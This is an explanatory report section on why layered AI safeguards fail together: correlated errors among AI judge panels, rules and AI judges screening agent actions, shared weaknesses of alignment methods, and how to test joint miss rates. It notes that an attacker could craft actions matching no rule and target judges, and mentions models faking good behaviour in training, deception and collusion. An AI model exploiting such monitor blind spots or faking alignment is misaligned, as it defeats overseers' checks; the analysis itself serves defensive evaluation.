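Researchers proposed "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to refusal training. Later work found that the two functioned in similar ways, so a developer that counted them as separate safeguards might have had little more than one. The case resembles that of UBS's three mortgage businesses.

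### Panels of AI judges

Developers often ask several models to judge the same output and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The effective number of independent votes in a panel of n judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independence predicted fewer than one. The panel scored 72.0%, barely above its best member's 71.8%.

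The questions were deliberately ambiguous, and the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. By the same calculation, human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on three sets of such questions, so they shared some errors, though fewer than the models did. Safeguards that look for clear-cut harm may do better than these judges.

Other panels also had shared errors. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, instruction style or random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product descriptions for online shops, 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful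 even when it is worth only a few independent judges.

### Rules and AI judges on the same actions

The most direct evidence on safeguards comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026). AI agents can delete files or send data to outsiders, so developers often check each action before the computer carries it out. Yang checked 560 harmful actions with a set of 174 fixed rules, which search the text for suspicious patterns, and with four AI judges.

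| Layers | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Actual joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The number of actions that both the rules and the judge missed was very close to what the multiplication rule predicts. The two judges together missed nearly five times as many actions as the rule predicts for them. Adding the second judge still halved the misses, from 10.5% to 5.2%, so even a heavily dependent layer can be worth having.

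Judges from different companies did little better than judges from the same one. This fits the idea that the rules added so much because they work in a different way, not because someone else made them.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to its value. When Yang added patterns for cloud computing to the rules, their miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% by the stricter of two scoring methods. But the AI judges had already caught nearly all of the additional actions the rules now caught, and the new patterns caught none that any combination of three judges had missed.

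Yang states that the results do not establish independence. Only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge, too few to rule out a moderate link between their failures. Developers had also tuned the rules on some of the test material. The rules missed 53% of 87 harmful actions from a less familiar area. Even if the two safeguards failed independently, rules with that miss rate would let through about half of the harmful actions the judge missed.

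Nobody in the experiment was trying to defeat the safeguards, so the near-independence of rules and judges applies to ordinary harmful actions and could disappear under attack. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules could write an action that none of them matches, and could target the judges too.

It is also unclear how much of the judges' shared error comes from hard cases. Yang's estimates range from 32% to 62%, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts a miss. Kohli attributes only about 7% of the panel's shortfall to difficulty on the main set of questions, though that figure concerns voting accuracy rather than joint misses. The answer affects what a developer should buy next, because a different model can fix a shared blind spot but may not help with a case that every model finds hard.

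### Which alignment methods share weaknesses

Filters and judges operate outside a model, while alignment methods try to make the model itself behave well. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether alignment methods also fail together. They point out that if ten methods each failed 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten would fail at once one time in ten billion. If the methods always failed together, all ten would fail one time in ten.

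One paper compares seven AI safety methods against seven conditions in which a method might fail. One is that a model learns to fake good behaviour early in training. Another is that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

Three of the cheapest methods came out almost the same:

- learning from human feedback,
- learning from feedback by another AI model,
- having a weaker model supervise a stronger one.

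All three are vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, including the two above. A developer that used all three together would be relying largely on one set of assumptions. Six of the seven methods could also fail if a model that behaves well in training generalises badly to new situations.

Some combinations look better, such as debate and representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and alter the internal patterns behind a behaviour. Dung and Mai's table lists only one definite weakness that the two share, dangerous generalisation from training. They recommend more work on combining them, though nobody had yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

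Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measured failure rates. The table and the text also disagree in places. The table lists iterated amplification, in which a person repeatedly breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI models, as safe from deception and collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The overlap among the three cheap methods seems better supported, because all three adjust a pretrained model with feedback on its outputs.

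Dung and Mai also show that developers now describe safety in terms of layers. Google DeepMind appealed to defence in depth when discussing misuse in its 2025 account of technical safety, and OpenAI listed it as a core principle in a statement on safety and alignment. The principle is sensible, but nobody can tell from it how much protection the layers provide together. A developer would have to publish joint miss rates and explain how it measured them.

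### Testing safeguards together

The remedies for banks suggest three tests for AI safeguards. The easiest is to take the cases that layer A missed and count how many layer B also misses. In Yang's data, one AI judge missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions. Another judge missed 29 of those 59, while the rules missed only seven of them.

The next table shows what to expect from three layers that each miss 5% of cases.

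| Test | If independent | If 10% of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| B misses a case that A missed | 5% | 14% |
| C misses a case that A and B both missed | 5% | 72% |

A common cause of this size is easy to detect. Under the common-cause model, about 1,400 harmful cases would include ten that both A and B missed, and C would miss about seven of those ten. If C were independent, it would probably miss none or one of them.

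Another test is to run every layer through the same severe scenario, as a bank does with its desks. A developer might collect harmful requests from a field that all the layers have had little exposure to, then count how many get past all of them. Testing each layer separately on different material cannot produce this count. The scenario should include people trying to defeat the whole system, because an average over ordinary requests leaves them out. As with bank stress tests, the result covers only the scenarios that someone thought of.

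The strictest approach gives no credit for untested independence. All three layers together cannot miss more cases than the best layer misses alone, so the developer in the example can always claim a miss rate of 1 in 20. A bank does the equivalent when it makes its desk limits add up to the firm's limit. The Basel compromise of giving half credit does not carry over well, because the average of 1 in 20 and 1 in 8,000 is about 1 in 40, which is only half the rate with no credit.

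A better compromise is to claim only what a joint test supports. Seven joint misses in 560 cases support a joint miss rate of at most about 2.3% with 95% confidence, which is somewhat higher than the 1.4% obtained by multiplying the safeguards' separate miss rates.

If tests show that safeguard layers tend to fail together, a developer can try to make them less alike. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends protections that measure different quantities or use different technologies, signal paths and power supplies. A rough equivalent for AI is to use fixed rules alongside an AI judge.

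More layers also mean more false alarms if any one layer can block a request. Three independent layers that each block 1% of harmless requests would together block almost 3%. Dependence helps here, because if all three blocked the same harmless requests, the total would still be only 1%. A developer therefore needs to measure the false alarms of the combined layers as well as their misses.

### The cost of proving 1 in 8,000

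A developer needs 59 harmful test cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that one layer's miss rate is at most 5%. Testing three layers this way takes 177 cases. Multiplying the three miss rates gives a combined rate of 1 in 8,000 from few tests, but this assumes that the layers fail independently.

Testing the 1 in 8,000 directly takes far more work. The number of cases n, with no joint miss, must satisfy

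(1 − 1/8,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n of about 24,000. If one case gets past all three layers, the developer needs about 38,000 cases in total to support the same claim. A useful shortcut is that, without any joint misses, the number of cases is about three divided by the target rate. In one part of Yang's data, the rules and each judge had no joint misses in 129 harmful actions, which sounds excellent but is compatible with a joint miss rate of up to 2.3%.

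Direct testing is infeasible for still lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. They also thought the arguments for assuming independence without experimental evidence were too weak.

A large developer can easily run 24,000 automated tests, but finding that many different harmful cases and labeling them correctly is harder. If the developer writes 240 cases and makes 100 small variations of each, the results within each group will be closely related, and the full test may provide little more information than the original 240 cases would.

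The tests also go out of date when a model changes. In Yang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 harmful actions, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, missed 95 but wrongly flagged far fewer harmless ones. For another judge, 50 of the 112 batches were answered by a different version from the one Yang had requested. A developer that does not record which version handled each case could run all 24,000 tests without knowing which set of safeguards had passed.
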